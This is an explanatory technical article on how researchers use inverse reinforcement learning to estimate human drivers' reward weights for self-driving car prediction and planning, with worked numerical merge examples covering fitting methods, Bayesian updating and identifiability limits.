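# Learning drivers' reward parameters from observed driving for use in self-driving cars

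## What a driver's reward parameters are

A driver's reward parameters are numbers that represent what the driver cares about, such as saving time, keeping a distance, having a smooth ride and not holding other people up. Researchers estimate these numbers from the way the person drives. They matter when, for example, a self-driving car on a freeway on-ramp will reach the merge point at about the same time as a car driven by a person. If the person eases off, the self-driving car can go in front; if not, it has to drop back and merge behind. Cameras and radar measure the other car's position and speed, but not whether its driver will make room, which depends on what that driver cares about.

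The estimate of a driver's reward parameters can change what the self-driving car does. In one ramp merge in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner that had assigned a high probability to the other driver being cautious merged in front and kept its desired speed, while planners whose estimates remained uncertain merged behind. Mistakes can also lead to collisions. In the on-ramp tests of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), the planner had to infer whether an approaching vehicle would yield or hold its speed. Over 20 runs, the new planner had no collisions, and two comparison planners had collision rates of 10% and 25%.

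### Features and weights

A reward function is a formula that scores how good a stretch of driving is for a driver. (Engineers often write a cost function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Its ingredients are features, meaning measurable quantities such as speed, the gap to the next car or the harshness of braking. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the feature counts for this driver. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the usual form, a weighted sum:

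R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here the f's are the features at one moment and the w's are their weights. Adding up R over successive moments gives the score of a whole manoeuvre. A negative weight marks something the driver avoids. If the driver always takes the best-scoring option, only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of the options.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) gives an example of a full set of features, applied to recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. Speed represents getting there quickly. Comfort has three features: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Risk from the car in front is e raised to minus the headway, where the headway is the number of seconds the driver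 would need to cover the gap. This is 0.37 at a headway of one second and 0.05 at three seconds, so the risk climbs steeply as the gap closes. A matching feature covers the car behind. Other features measure the braking that the driver's move would force on others and flag collisions.

Choosing these features takes judgement. For example, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), a merging study, scores risk by the difference between two cars' arrival times at the merge point, scaled so that the same difference counts as more dangerous when both cars are close to that point.

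In this scheme "aggressive" and "cautious" are not extra ingredients. They are different settings of the same weights. The merging study creates a variety of surrounding drivers by varying the weights in their reward functions while it holds the self-driving car's own weight fixed. *Drive My Way* (2026) does something similar for the self-driving car itself, with conservative, neutral and aggressive styles that put different weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. (A language model proposes those weights and experts revise them, so they do not come from anyone's observed driving.)

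### One set of weights, several manoeuvres

In this on-ramp example with invented numbers, the driver is now the person already on the freeway, who sees a car about to merge. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1. A hurried driver has a weight of −5 on time lost and −1 on each other feature. A cautious driver has weights of −1 on time lost, −4 on closeness to other cars, −2 on harshness and −2 on other people's delay.

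| Option | Time lost | Closeness | Harshness | Others' delay | Hurried driver's score | Cautious driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| Ease off, road clear behind | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Ease off, truck close behind | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −3.5 | −5.2 |
| Move into an empty left lane | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

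With one set of weights, the cautious driver does three different things depending on the traffic. If the left lane is full and the road behind is clear, the cautious driver makes room and the hurried driver holds speed, as their labels suggest. If the left lane is full but a truck is close behind the cautious driver, the reward for easing off drops to −5.2 while the reward for holding speed stays at −3.4, so the cautious driver holds speed. Anyone who saw only that moment would take this for aggression. If the left lane is empty, both drivers move over, and their behavior doesn't show which is which.

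Recorded traffic has similar cases. One driver whom Huang and colleagues studied gave speed more weight than comfort and disliked making others brake. Staying in lane at that speed meant getting closer to the car ahead, and moving left would have slowed a car behind, so the model gave moving right a probability of nearly 75%, and the driver moved right. The model produces probabilities because it assumes a noisily rational driver, who picks better-scoring options more often but not always. With no car close behind on the left, the same weights might well have favored moving left. A second driver cared mostly about comfort. The model gave staying in lane a probability of 88%, and the driver did so even though the left lane was faster.

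Estimated rewards can guide a car in situations that the demonstrator never met, which is the main reason for estimating rewards instead of copying actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that blindly following a recorded path would fail on a highway because the traffic is different each time. Behaviour cloning is a less rigid form of copying, in which software learns a general mapping from situations to actions. But Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain that small errors accumulate and carry the car into unfamiliar situations, where the mapping is unreliable. Their example is a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Having learned to turn right at a particular intersection doesn't help it at one the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert prefers high speed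 limits and few stop signs, it can choose a sensible route there.

Abbeel and Ng also tested this on a simulated 128-by-128 grid. An algorithm that learned a reward needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than one that copied the expert's moves. The test suited the method because the true reward was a weighted sum of features that the algorithm was given.

Nobody can be sure of that with human drivers, and the weights may also change. Huang and colleagues assume that each driver's weights are constant over a recording of 50 to 70 seconds on one 640-metre stretch of highway, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in the real world. *Drive My Way* drops this assumption and sets the weights according to the scene and the passenger's instruction. The more the weights depend on the scene, the less useful an estimate from one road is on another, so the case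 for learning rewards rather than copying driving is strongest where a driver's priorities are steady and only the traffic changes.

### Behaviour parameters and passing states

Many numbers that describe a driver are not reward parameters. Traffic researchers often use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance and relative speed to the car ahead. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists the model's five parameters: the minimum gap, the desired time gap, the maximum acceleration, the preferred deceleration and the maximum desired speed. These are behaviour parameters, because the formula produces the driving directly, without comparing options or maximising a score.

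Reward parameters and the parameters of a driving rule often have the same everyday meaning, such as a preferred speed, but they differ when the situation changes. The Intelligent Driver Model reacts only to the car in front, so a desired time gap of 1.2 seconds can't be used to predict whether the driver will let someone in from a ramp. For lane changes, engineers have to add a second rule with its own parameters, such as a "politeness factor". A reward function can cover the ramp if its features describe that situation. Predicting the driver with a reward function takes more computation, because the software has to generate the options and score each one, while the Intelligent Driver Model needs one line of arithmetic.

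Neither kind of parameter describes the driver's current intentions or attention. If the person on the freeway does not slow down for the merging car, the reason could be a heavy weight on time, a plan to take the next exit, or a glance at a phone. A driver in a hurry will probably still brake if the gap becomes dangerous, because closeness also carries some weight, but a driver looking at a phone may not brake at all. A planner that mistakes distraction for a heavy weight on time will therefore overestimate how likely the driver is to brake when the gap is dangerous.

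Brown and colleagues use "internal state" for everything that shapes a driver's actions but that sensors cannot measure. They divide it into intentions, which are what the driver is trying to do, and traits, which affect how the driver does it. They count distraction and fatigue as traits, along with skills and preferences. For estimating rewards, it seems better to keep distraction separate, because a preference can carry over to the next trip while a glance at a phone is over in seconds. The line between intentions and traits is not sharp either. Brown and colleagues note that the decision to change lanes, an intention by their definition, can also simply result from maximising a reward.

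### From the first algorithms to five driving styles

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from the behaviour that it presumably produced, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the behaviour that scores best. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which he published with Andrew Ng in 2000, presented three algorithms. Two required the agent's complete policy, the rule that gives an action for every situation. The third needed only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that anyone has of a human driver. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that the paper identified and that the field still faces.

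Abbeel and Ng brought IRL to driving. They remark that they could drive competently but could not write down the weights for "driving well". In their simulator the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so the driver decided only which lane to take and whether to leave the road. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

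For a "nice" style that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the learned weights were −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right lane. The learned driver spent about 60% of its time in that lane, as the demonstrator had. For a "nasty" style that tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. The match was looser for this style, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32%. Abbeel and Ng judged the imitation by eye and picked each final policy by inspection from those the algorithm produced. Their theory guarantees driving that scores close to the demonstrator's but guarantees nothing about the weights, although these "generally make intuitive sense".

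### Predicting a driver, or setting the car's own objective

Suppose an engineer has estimated the nasty driver's weights. A nearby self-driving car could use them to predict what that driver will do next, and the prediction would be wrong without the positive weight on collisions. The same weights would be unacceptable as the self-driving car's own objective, because the car would then choose actions that hit people.

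Both uses also occur outside self-driving cars. Arora and Doshi cite helicopter control, where IRL recovered an expert operator's preferences over 24 features so that a machine could fly the same manoeuvres. They also cite taxis, where the aim was to predict the route.

The software in a conventional self-driving car runs in stages. Perception uses sensor data to build a model of the surroundings, including the position and speed of each vehicle. Prediction estimates how those surroundings will change over the next few seconds. Planning then determines what the car itself will do. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour such as following or yielding, and computing a trajectory. The trajectory planner uses the predictions to search for the steering and acceleration that minimise a cost function, while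 keeping the car within its physical limits and out of space that others occupy.

The prediction stage uses estimates of other drivers' weights. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses IRL to estimate each vehicle's social value orientation, a measure of how much its driver weighs another's reward against their own, and feeds the result to a model that predicts trajectories. The planning stage uses an estimate meant for the car's own objective as its cost function. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) trains a reward model on a person's own trajectories to learn their style, so that the car can drive the same way. At a merge, prediction can't be completed before planning, because what the other driver does depends partly on what the self-driving car does, so the planner needs both sets of weights at once.

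The two uses also differ in how much driving there is to learn from. A car's owner can supply hours of it, and an engineer can fit the weights before the car uses them. A stranger in the next lane is in view for seconds, so the car has to estimate that driver's weights while driving. For strangers, Huang and colleagues suggest collecting reward functions for different driving styles in advance, then working out while driving which one fits. They also mention that cars might one day transmit their drivers' reward functions to each other.

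Some newer systems replace the chain with a single learned model that goes from sensor data straight to driving. Such a model need not contain a separate cost function that could take estimated weights. A reward can still shape the model during training, which adjusts the model to increase that reward. *Drive My Way* uses its weighted reward this way. An explicit objective can also remain outside the model, because engineers frequently wrap classical planning and control algorithms around a learned driver as a safety layer, according to Gammelli and colleagues.

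## How driving is turned into an estimate of reward weights

To estimate a driver's reward weights, researchers assume a rule that gives the probability of each manoeuvre under any set of weights. Software then searches for weights that make the observed driving probable. The same rule works whether the weights are estimated in advance or on the road, but the search method differs.

### The noisily rational driver

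Most methods assume a noisily rational driver, for whom the probability of a trajectory ζ (a path together with its timing) is

P(ζ) = exp(β·R(ζ)) / Z

R(ζ) is the trajectory's reward and β is the rationality coefficient. Z is the sum of exp(β·R) over all trajectories available to the driver, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a driver on a freeway sees a car about to merge. Yielding delays the driver by 2 seconds, while holding position adds 2 units of closeness. Time has a weight of 1, and closeness has a weight of 2 for a cautious driver and 0.5 for an aggressive one. The weights are penalties, so the reward is minus the weighted sum. Yielding has a reward of −2 for both drivers, while holding has a reward of −4 for the cautious driver and −1 for the aggressive one. With a coefficient of 1, the cautious driver yields with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88,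 and the aggressive driver with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.27.

The model uses only the difference between the two scores. If every cost in the example doubled, the cautious driver would yield 98% of the time, because the model makes drivers more consistent when the scores are further apart. Doubling the coefficient has the same effect. At a coefficient of zero, the driver chooses each option half the time, and as the coefficient grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%.

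The coefficient only multiplies the reward in the formula, so a coefficient of 2 can't be told apart from weights that are twice as large. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sets it to 1. The overall size of the weights then reflects how consistently the person drives, so an erratic driver gets small weights on everything.

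The model can apply to whole trajectories or to single actions, and the two versions can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses an action at each fork, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the single-action version, since routes with the same reward should be equally likely. The whole-route version also predicted slightly better on taxi trips around Pittsburgh. The single-action version is still used, for example by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who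 score each action by the total reward the driver can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible.

### The maximum-entropy fit

Besides being convenient, the exponential formula gives a way to choose among mixtures of driving that have the same average feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learned driver's score depends on matching the demonstrator's totals, but many mixtures do this. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out, so that it contains no preference beyond what the totals require. That distribution has the exponential form above.

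Fitting it is ordinary maximum likelihood, as Gammelli and colleagues explain: the software looks for the weights that give the observed driving the highest probability. Write f(ζ) for a trajectory's feature totals and w·f(ζ) for their weighted sum, which is the reward. The logarithm of the probability is

log P(ζ) = β w·f(ζ) − log Z

To improve the weights, the software needs to know how this quantity changes when one weight, wₖ, changes a little. The first term changes by β times the trajectory's total for feature k. The change in log Z works out to β times the average total for feature k over all trajectories, with each trajectory counted according to its probability. The slope is therefore

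∂ log P(ζ) / ∂wₖ = β [ fₖ(ζ) − Σ P(ζ′) fₖ(ζ′) ]

The slope for each weight is the observed total of its feature minus the total expected under the model. For several observed trajectories, the software adds the slopes together. It then moves each weight in the direction of its slope, recomputes the expected totals and repeats until they match the observed totals.

For example, suppose one driver meets the merge above ten times, yielding seven times and holding three times. The weight on time stays at 1, and the closeness weight starts at 1. The observed closeness is 3 × 2 = 6 units. At the starting weights the two options tie, so the model predicts five holds and 10 units. The driver kept further away than predicted, so the closeness weight should rise. If each step is a tenth of the slope, the weight rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The model now predicts 6.2 units, and the next step takes the weight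 to 1.42, where the predicted total is 6.03. The exact answer is only slightly higher. Repeats of one situation cannot also determine the weight on time, because raising both weights by the same amount leaves the predicted choice unchanged.

When the reward is a weighted sum and the car responds predictably to its controls, the likelihood has a single peak, so the starting weights don't affect the result. But that peak can be at an infinite weight. If the driver had yielded all ten times, the closeness weight would have to grow without limit for the model to match the observed total of zero. Engineers prevent this by penalizing large weights. Huang and colleagues subtract 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. With that penalty, ten yields out of ten would give a closeness weight of about 3.8, which depends as much on the penalty as on the driver.

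### Sampling candidate trajectories

The expected total is the difficult part of the calculation because it sums over everything the driver could have done. If a driver can brake, coast or accelerate at each tenth of a second, five seconds of driving contain 3⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 7 × 10²³.

Ziebart and colleagues represented the Pittsburgh area as more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Their algorithm avoids listing every route by sharing calculations between routes that pass through the same segment. It works backwards from the destination and computes, for each segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes onward. These values give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each segment.

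This only works if the number of possible states is manageable. A car in traffic has a continuous position, speed and heading. Dividing each of the two position coordinates, speed and heading into 100 values gives 100 million states for one car and 10¹⁶ for two. So researchers need an approximation for manoeuvres, as opposed to routes.

The most direct approach is to generate a small set of candidate trajectories and treat them as the only options. Huang and colleagues did this for five-second clips of their highway recordings. Each candidate ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at one of 11 speeds from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it. That makes at most 33 candidates, and a smooth polynomial curve connects the start of each to its end. The software then simulates every candidate. Other cars repeat their recorded movements unless the candidate brings the driver's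 car too close in front of them, in which case the Intelligent Driver Model makes them brake.

Each candidate's feature totals don't depend on the weights, so the software runs the simulation only once and stores the totals. Each of the 200 rounds of adjustment then only recalculates the candidates' probabilities and compares the expected totals with the driver's. Fitting one driver from 35 clips took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor, and the simulation took most of that time.

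A poor set of candidate trajectories can badly distort the weights. Suppose a generator produces nine slightly different ways of yielding at the merge and only one way of holding. Because the model assigns probability to each trajectory, it would predict that the aggressive driver yields 77% of the time instead of 27%. To fit a driver who actually holds 73% of the time, the closeness weight would have to fall from 0.5 to −0.6, as if the driver enjoyed being close to other cars. Wu and colleagues correct for such imbalances by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin contains roughly the same number of candidates. Their generator also produces separate speed profiles for "yield" and "pass" at a roundabout, so both decisions are included.

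Missing or unrealistic candidates also make the estimate worse. When Huang and colleagues had the other cars follow their recorded paths regardless of what the modelled car did, some reasonable manoeuvres appeared to end in a crash and were dropped from the comparison. The resulting weights fitted the training clips slightly better but the held-out clips slightly worse.

The choice of recorded moments has a similar effect. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted weights for pairs of people riding small powered vehicles side by side through an indoor corridor. The riders nearly always cruised, and a fit to cruising alone would not have penalized standing still. Morales and Ferreri therefore took a quarter of their 900 samples from moments when the speed was below 0.6 m/s. A person's actual path is almost never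 among the candidates, so they treated the candidate closest to what the person did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice.

In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) generate candidate trajectories instead of taking them from a fixed list. They start with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and repeatedly adjust it to lower its cost, adding random noise at each step. After enough steps, this samples a trajectory with roughly the probability that the current weights assign to it. As a shortcut, they also propose leaving out the noise, so that the procedure ends at a single best trajectory, and using that trajectory's features in place of the expected totals.

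The shortcut suits an engineer who wants a car to drive well, but it loses information about inconsistent drivers. At the ten merges above, the best trajectory is either always to yield or always to hold, so the model's expected closeness is either 0 or 20 units and cannot match the observed 6. The closeness weight would hover around 1, where yielding and holding have equal reward, instead of settling at 1.42.

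### The local approximation of Levine and Koltun

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) examine how the reward changes when the driver's recorded actions change slightly, which avoids generating alternatives. If the driver was optimising, small changes in any direction should lower the reward, so the observed driving should be near a local maximum.

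Let u be the driver's list of steering, accelerator and brake commands, d numbers in all. The gradient g contains the slope of the reward in each of these numbers. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change, and hence how sharply the hill curves. The reward of a nearby list ũ is approximately

R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Putting this quadratic into the exponential formula turns the probability into a bell curve. The sum over all trajectories becomes the area under a bell curve, for which there is an exact formula. This step is called the Laplace approximation. R(u) cancels, and with a coefficient of 1 the result is

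log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

On a hilltop, H is negative in every direction, so the first term is zero when the slope is zero and negative otherwise. It penalises weights under which the driver could easily have done better. The second term contains the determinant of −H, which is the product of the curvatures in d independent directions. It favours weights under which the hill falls away steeply, making the driver's choice clearly better than nearby alternatives. The last term is a constant.

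The determinant is necessary because the slope term alone has a useless solution. If all the weights shrink towards zero, the reward becomes flat, every slope vanishes and any driving counts as optimal. The determinant prevents this because its logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the curvature vanishes.

An example with a single number shows how the slope and determinant terms balance. Suppose a driver decides how many seconds u to give up for a merging car, with the reward −a[u + (2 − u)²]. This reward penalizes delay, and also the closeness that remains if the delay is under two seconds. The best delay is 1.5 seconds for any positive a, so a only sets how much the driver minds deviating from it. The driver gives up 1.3 seconds on one occasion and 1.7 on another. Over both occasions, the slope term is −0.08a and the determinant term is log(2a). Their sum is highest at a = 12.5. With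 this value, the model predicts delays that vary around 1.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, which matches the distance of each observation from 1.5. The fitted a therefore reflects how consistently the driver chooses delays near the best one.

The method considers only behaviour close to the driver's own, so the driver does not need to have found the best option overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In their navigation tests with examples that were only locally optimal, the new method converged to the right behaviour, while standard maximum-entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had. They also applied a version with a more flexible reward than a weighted sum to people driving in a simulator. From 13-second examples, it learned to imitate an aggressive driver who cut off other cars,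 an evasive driver and a tailgater. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h against the person's 158.2, but spent 12.5 seconds just in front of other cars against the person's 16.7. The learned tailgater was a looser match, averaging 97.5 km/h against the person's 115.3.

The local approximation has a serious weakness for merging. It compares a driver who held position with one who held position slightly faster or slower, but not with one who yielded, even though whether to yield was the decision that mattered. The features must also change smoothly, which rules out a simple collision flag. The formula fails if the reward curves upward around the recorded driving instead of downward, and Levine and Koltun start the search with an artificial extra feature to prevent this. Wu and colleagues add that the gradients and the inverse of the Hessian take a long time to compute for long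 trajectories, and Xu and colleagues doubt that the approximation is accurate for complicated costs. Sampling therefore seems better where a driver picks between distinct manoeuvres, and the local approximation where the question is how smoothly or how closely someone drives within one manoeuvre.

### Updating the estimate on the road

On the road, the planner usually starts with a set of candidate weights that engineers have prepared. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability of the observed action under that candidate.

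Suppose the planner initially considers the driver at the merge equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and the driver then holds position. An aggressive driver does this with probability 0.73 and a cautious one with probability 0.12, so the probability of "aggressive" rises from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. A second hold raises it to 0.97 if the planner treats it as independent of the first. The predicted probability of yielding is an average over the two types, weighted by how likely each type is. It starts at 0.57 and falls to 0.35 after the first hold and 0.28 after the second. It can't fall below 0.27, the probability that an aggressive driver yields, however long the driver keeps holding.

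How fast the belief moves depends on the rationality coefficient, which the engineer has to assume:

| Rationality coefficient | Cautious driver yields | Aggressive driver yields | Probability of "aggressive" after one hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

If real drivers are less consistent than the planner assumes, it will become too certain too soon.

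Treating observations as independent can cause larger errors. A driver who has decided to hold will still be holding a tenth of a second later, so the second reading adds almost no information. If the planner counted ten readings a second as separate choices, half a second of holding would raise the probability of "aggressive" above 0.999.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, use Bayes' rule to estimate how much weight a driver gives to their own interests, to courtesy (leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed), and to making the other driver's reaction predictable. The software samples sets of these weights and scores each set by the probability it gives to the last few moments of driving, compared with generated alternatives. In the published algorithm, these stretches of driving overlap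 from one update to the next, so the same movement counts several times and the belief about the weights will tend to be overconfident. Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, use the same update to estimate a single number that sets the balance between selfishness and courtesy.

Both algorithms finish by averaging the candidates into one estimate, which is convenient but may match none of them. In the merge example, the average closeness weight before the first hold is 1.25. A driver with that weight would yield with probability 0.62, but the correct prediction from the full belief is 0.57. The average also doesn't show that the driver's true probability of yielding is either 0.88 or 0.27, and a planner needs both figures to decide whether to wait for more evidence.

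Two candidates are easy to handle, but real weights can take any value. A particle filter therefore represents the belief as a large collection of samples, called particles, each of which is one possible set of weights. For example, a filter might start with 1,000 particles for the closeness weight, with 200 at each of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. When the driver holds, the filter scores each particle by the probability of holding under its weight, from 0.88 at zero down to 0.12 at two. It then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the scores. On average, about 350 of them will be at zero and fewer than 50 at two, and the mean weight drops from 1 to 0.6. In practice, the particles start at random values, and engineers usually add a small random change to each copy so that the collection doesn't shrink to a few repeated values.

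The published driving examples mostly apply this to behaviour parameters. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) estimates each driver's desired speed and amount of randomness in the Intelligent Driver Model, assuming both stay constant while the car is in view. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) uses a particle filter for merging because particles can represent complicated beliefs, such as one with separate peaks for cautious and aggressive drivers. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) also uses weighted particles inside the planner, to represent the belief that would result from each future the planner considers.

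The same filter works for reward weights, but it takes more computation because it must compute the probabilities of all the candidate trajectories for each particle. The trajectories' features are the same for every particle, so the computation stays manageable as long as the number of candidates is small.

Bayes' rule can also be applied to recorded driving, as in Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The maximum-entropy fit returns only the best set of weights, so it doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. Early versions of Bayesian IRL sampled from the distribution and had to solve a complete planning problem repeatedly, which limited them to small problems. Bajgar and colleagues make the method faster by first estimating the long-term value of each action, then deriving the rewards from those values. They tested it on 100 random grid worlds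 with known rewards. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. In a simulated highway environment, it matched the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, although all the methods did so with three.

### One reward for everyone, for each driver or for each style

Researchers using any of these methods have to decide whose driving to pool. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to 25 taxi drivers, using GPS recordings of 100,000 miles of driving. Wu and colleagues also fitted one reward to many drivers and describe it as "essentially an averaged result". Pooling provides plenty of data and loses little if drivers want similar things. Morales and Ferreri checked this by refitting their weights ten times, leaving out one pair of riders each time, and the weights still ranked the missing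 pair's actual choices high among the candidates.

If drivers differ, weights fitted to all of them together may not describe any of them. Suppose half of all drivers are cautious and half aggressive, as in the merge example. Together they yield 57% of the time, and a single closeness weight fitted to all of them is 1.15. This weight correctly predicts how often a random stranger will yield at first, but after the stranger has held once instead of yielding, the pooled model still predicts 57%, while a model that updates a belief over the two types predicts 35%. Koev (2026) warns of a worse outcome with more complex learned rewards in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. If the recordings contain equal numbers of two conflicting styles, the reward can settle on one of them arbitrarily or swing back and forth between them during training.

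Fitting each driver separately avoids the averaging but leaves much less data for each fit. Huang and colleagues cut their recording of each driver, about a minute long, into 50 five-second clips. Those clips have to overlap, so they contain less independent evidence than 50 separate clips would. The individual fits still predicted held-out clips better than a shared reward did, though their advantage shrank when the software had to forecast the surrounding cars instead of using their recorded movements.

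A cluster fit assumes that there are a few types of driver, each with its own weights, and that nobody knows in advance which type each driver is. Koev describes the usual procedure, expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule and each type's current weights to calculate the probability that each driver belongs to each type. The second refits each type's weights to all the drivers, counting each driver according to those probabilities. For example, if the aggressive and cautious types above are equally likely at the start, a driver who holds at three merges out of four has a probability of 0.986 of being aggressive. That driver's choices then count almost entirely towards the aggressive weights. The two steps repeat until the weights stop changing.

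The engineer has to choose the number of types, and Koev notes that fitting several rewards takes considerably more computation than fitting one. The fitted clusters provide the short list of candidate weights that Bayes' rule needs on the road, and the share of drivers in each type provides the starting probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* explains that fitting in advance can use unlimited data and computing time but typically misses individual differences, while fitting on the road captures them but has little data or time. This trade-off makes it attractive to combine the two, but a driver who resembles none of the prepared types will still get a confident label, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other.

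## What observation alone cannot reveal about a driver

More recorded driving makes an estimate of a driver's weights more precise, but no amount of it removes all the uncertainty. Even if an engineer knew exactly how often a driver takes each action in every situation the driver has met, more than one set of preferences could explain those frequencies. A driver with quite different preferences who misjudges the traffic could also produce them.

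### Different rewards, same driving

The rationality coefficient only multiplies the reward, so doubling all the weights and halving the coefficient leaves every probability unchanged. For the cautious driver at the merge, doubling the weights changes the rewards for yielding and holding from −2 and −4 to −4 and −8. Halving the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 brings the exponents back to −2 and −4, so the driver still yields 88% of the time.

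Predicting one driver's behavior doesn't require separating the coefficient from the weights, because the prediction depends only on their product. Comparing drivers is riskier, because large fitted weights can reflect either strong preferences or just consistent driving. The scale of the weights also matters when software adds an estimated reward to another quantity, such as another person's reward or a fixed penalty for collisions, because the observed driving doesn't determine how large the estimated reward should be relative to that quantity.

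Adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the driver's choices either. If the driver is perfectly rational, a constant reward explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The noisily rational model excludes that explanation, since a driver with a constant reward would choose at random. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the logarithm of each action's observed probability is also a reward that always fits. For the cautious driver, this reward is −0.13 for yielding and −2.13 for holding. The difference is 2, as before, so the fit is perfect. Yet this reward has no terms for seconds or closeness, so it can't predict what the driver would do at a merge where yielding would take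 longer.

When a manoeuvre has several steps, rewards can also differ by what researchers call potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the following change leaves the best behaviour as it was:

R′ = R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ assigns each situation an arbitrary number, called its potential. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. If γ is 1, the potentials in the middle of a manoeuvre cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving only the last potential minus the first. All the driver's options start from the same situation, so if the potential at the end is zero, every option's total changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to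 preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

Suppose the cautious driver gets a reward of −2 for the delay of easing off and −4 for ending up in a tight gap. On a dry road, easing off always opens a safe gap, so the total is −2 for easing off and −4 for not easing off. Now suppose the open gap has a potential of 3, every other state has a potential of zero, and each change in potential is added to the reward. This adds 3 to the reward for easing off and subtracts 3 when the driver leaves the open gap, so the totals are unchanged. But the immediate reward for easing off is now +1, so an engineer who fitted this version would conclude that the driver likes easing off.

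On a wet road, easing off might open the gap only half the time. The original reward for easing off is then −2 − ½ × 4 = −4, the same as for holding, so the driver yields 50% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the driver still receives 3 for easing off every time but loses it again only half the time, so the total is −2.5 and the predicted probability of yielding is 82%. The two rewards gave the same predictions at every dry merge, but they give different ones here. The bonus would have cancelled on both roads if it had depended on the gap opening, but nobody could tell from dry-road driving whether the bonus was for opening the gap or for easing off.

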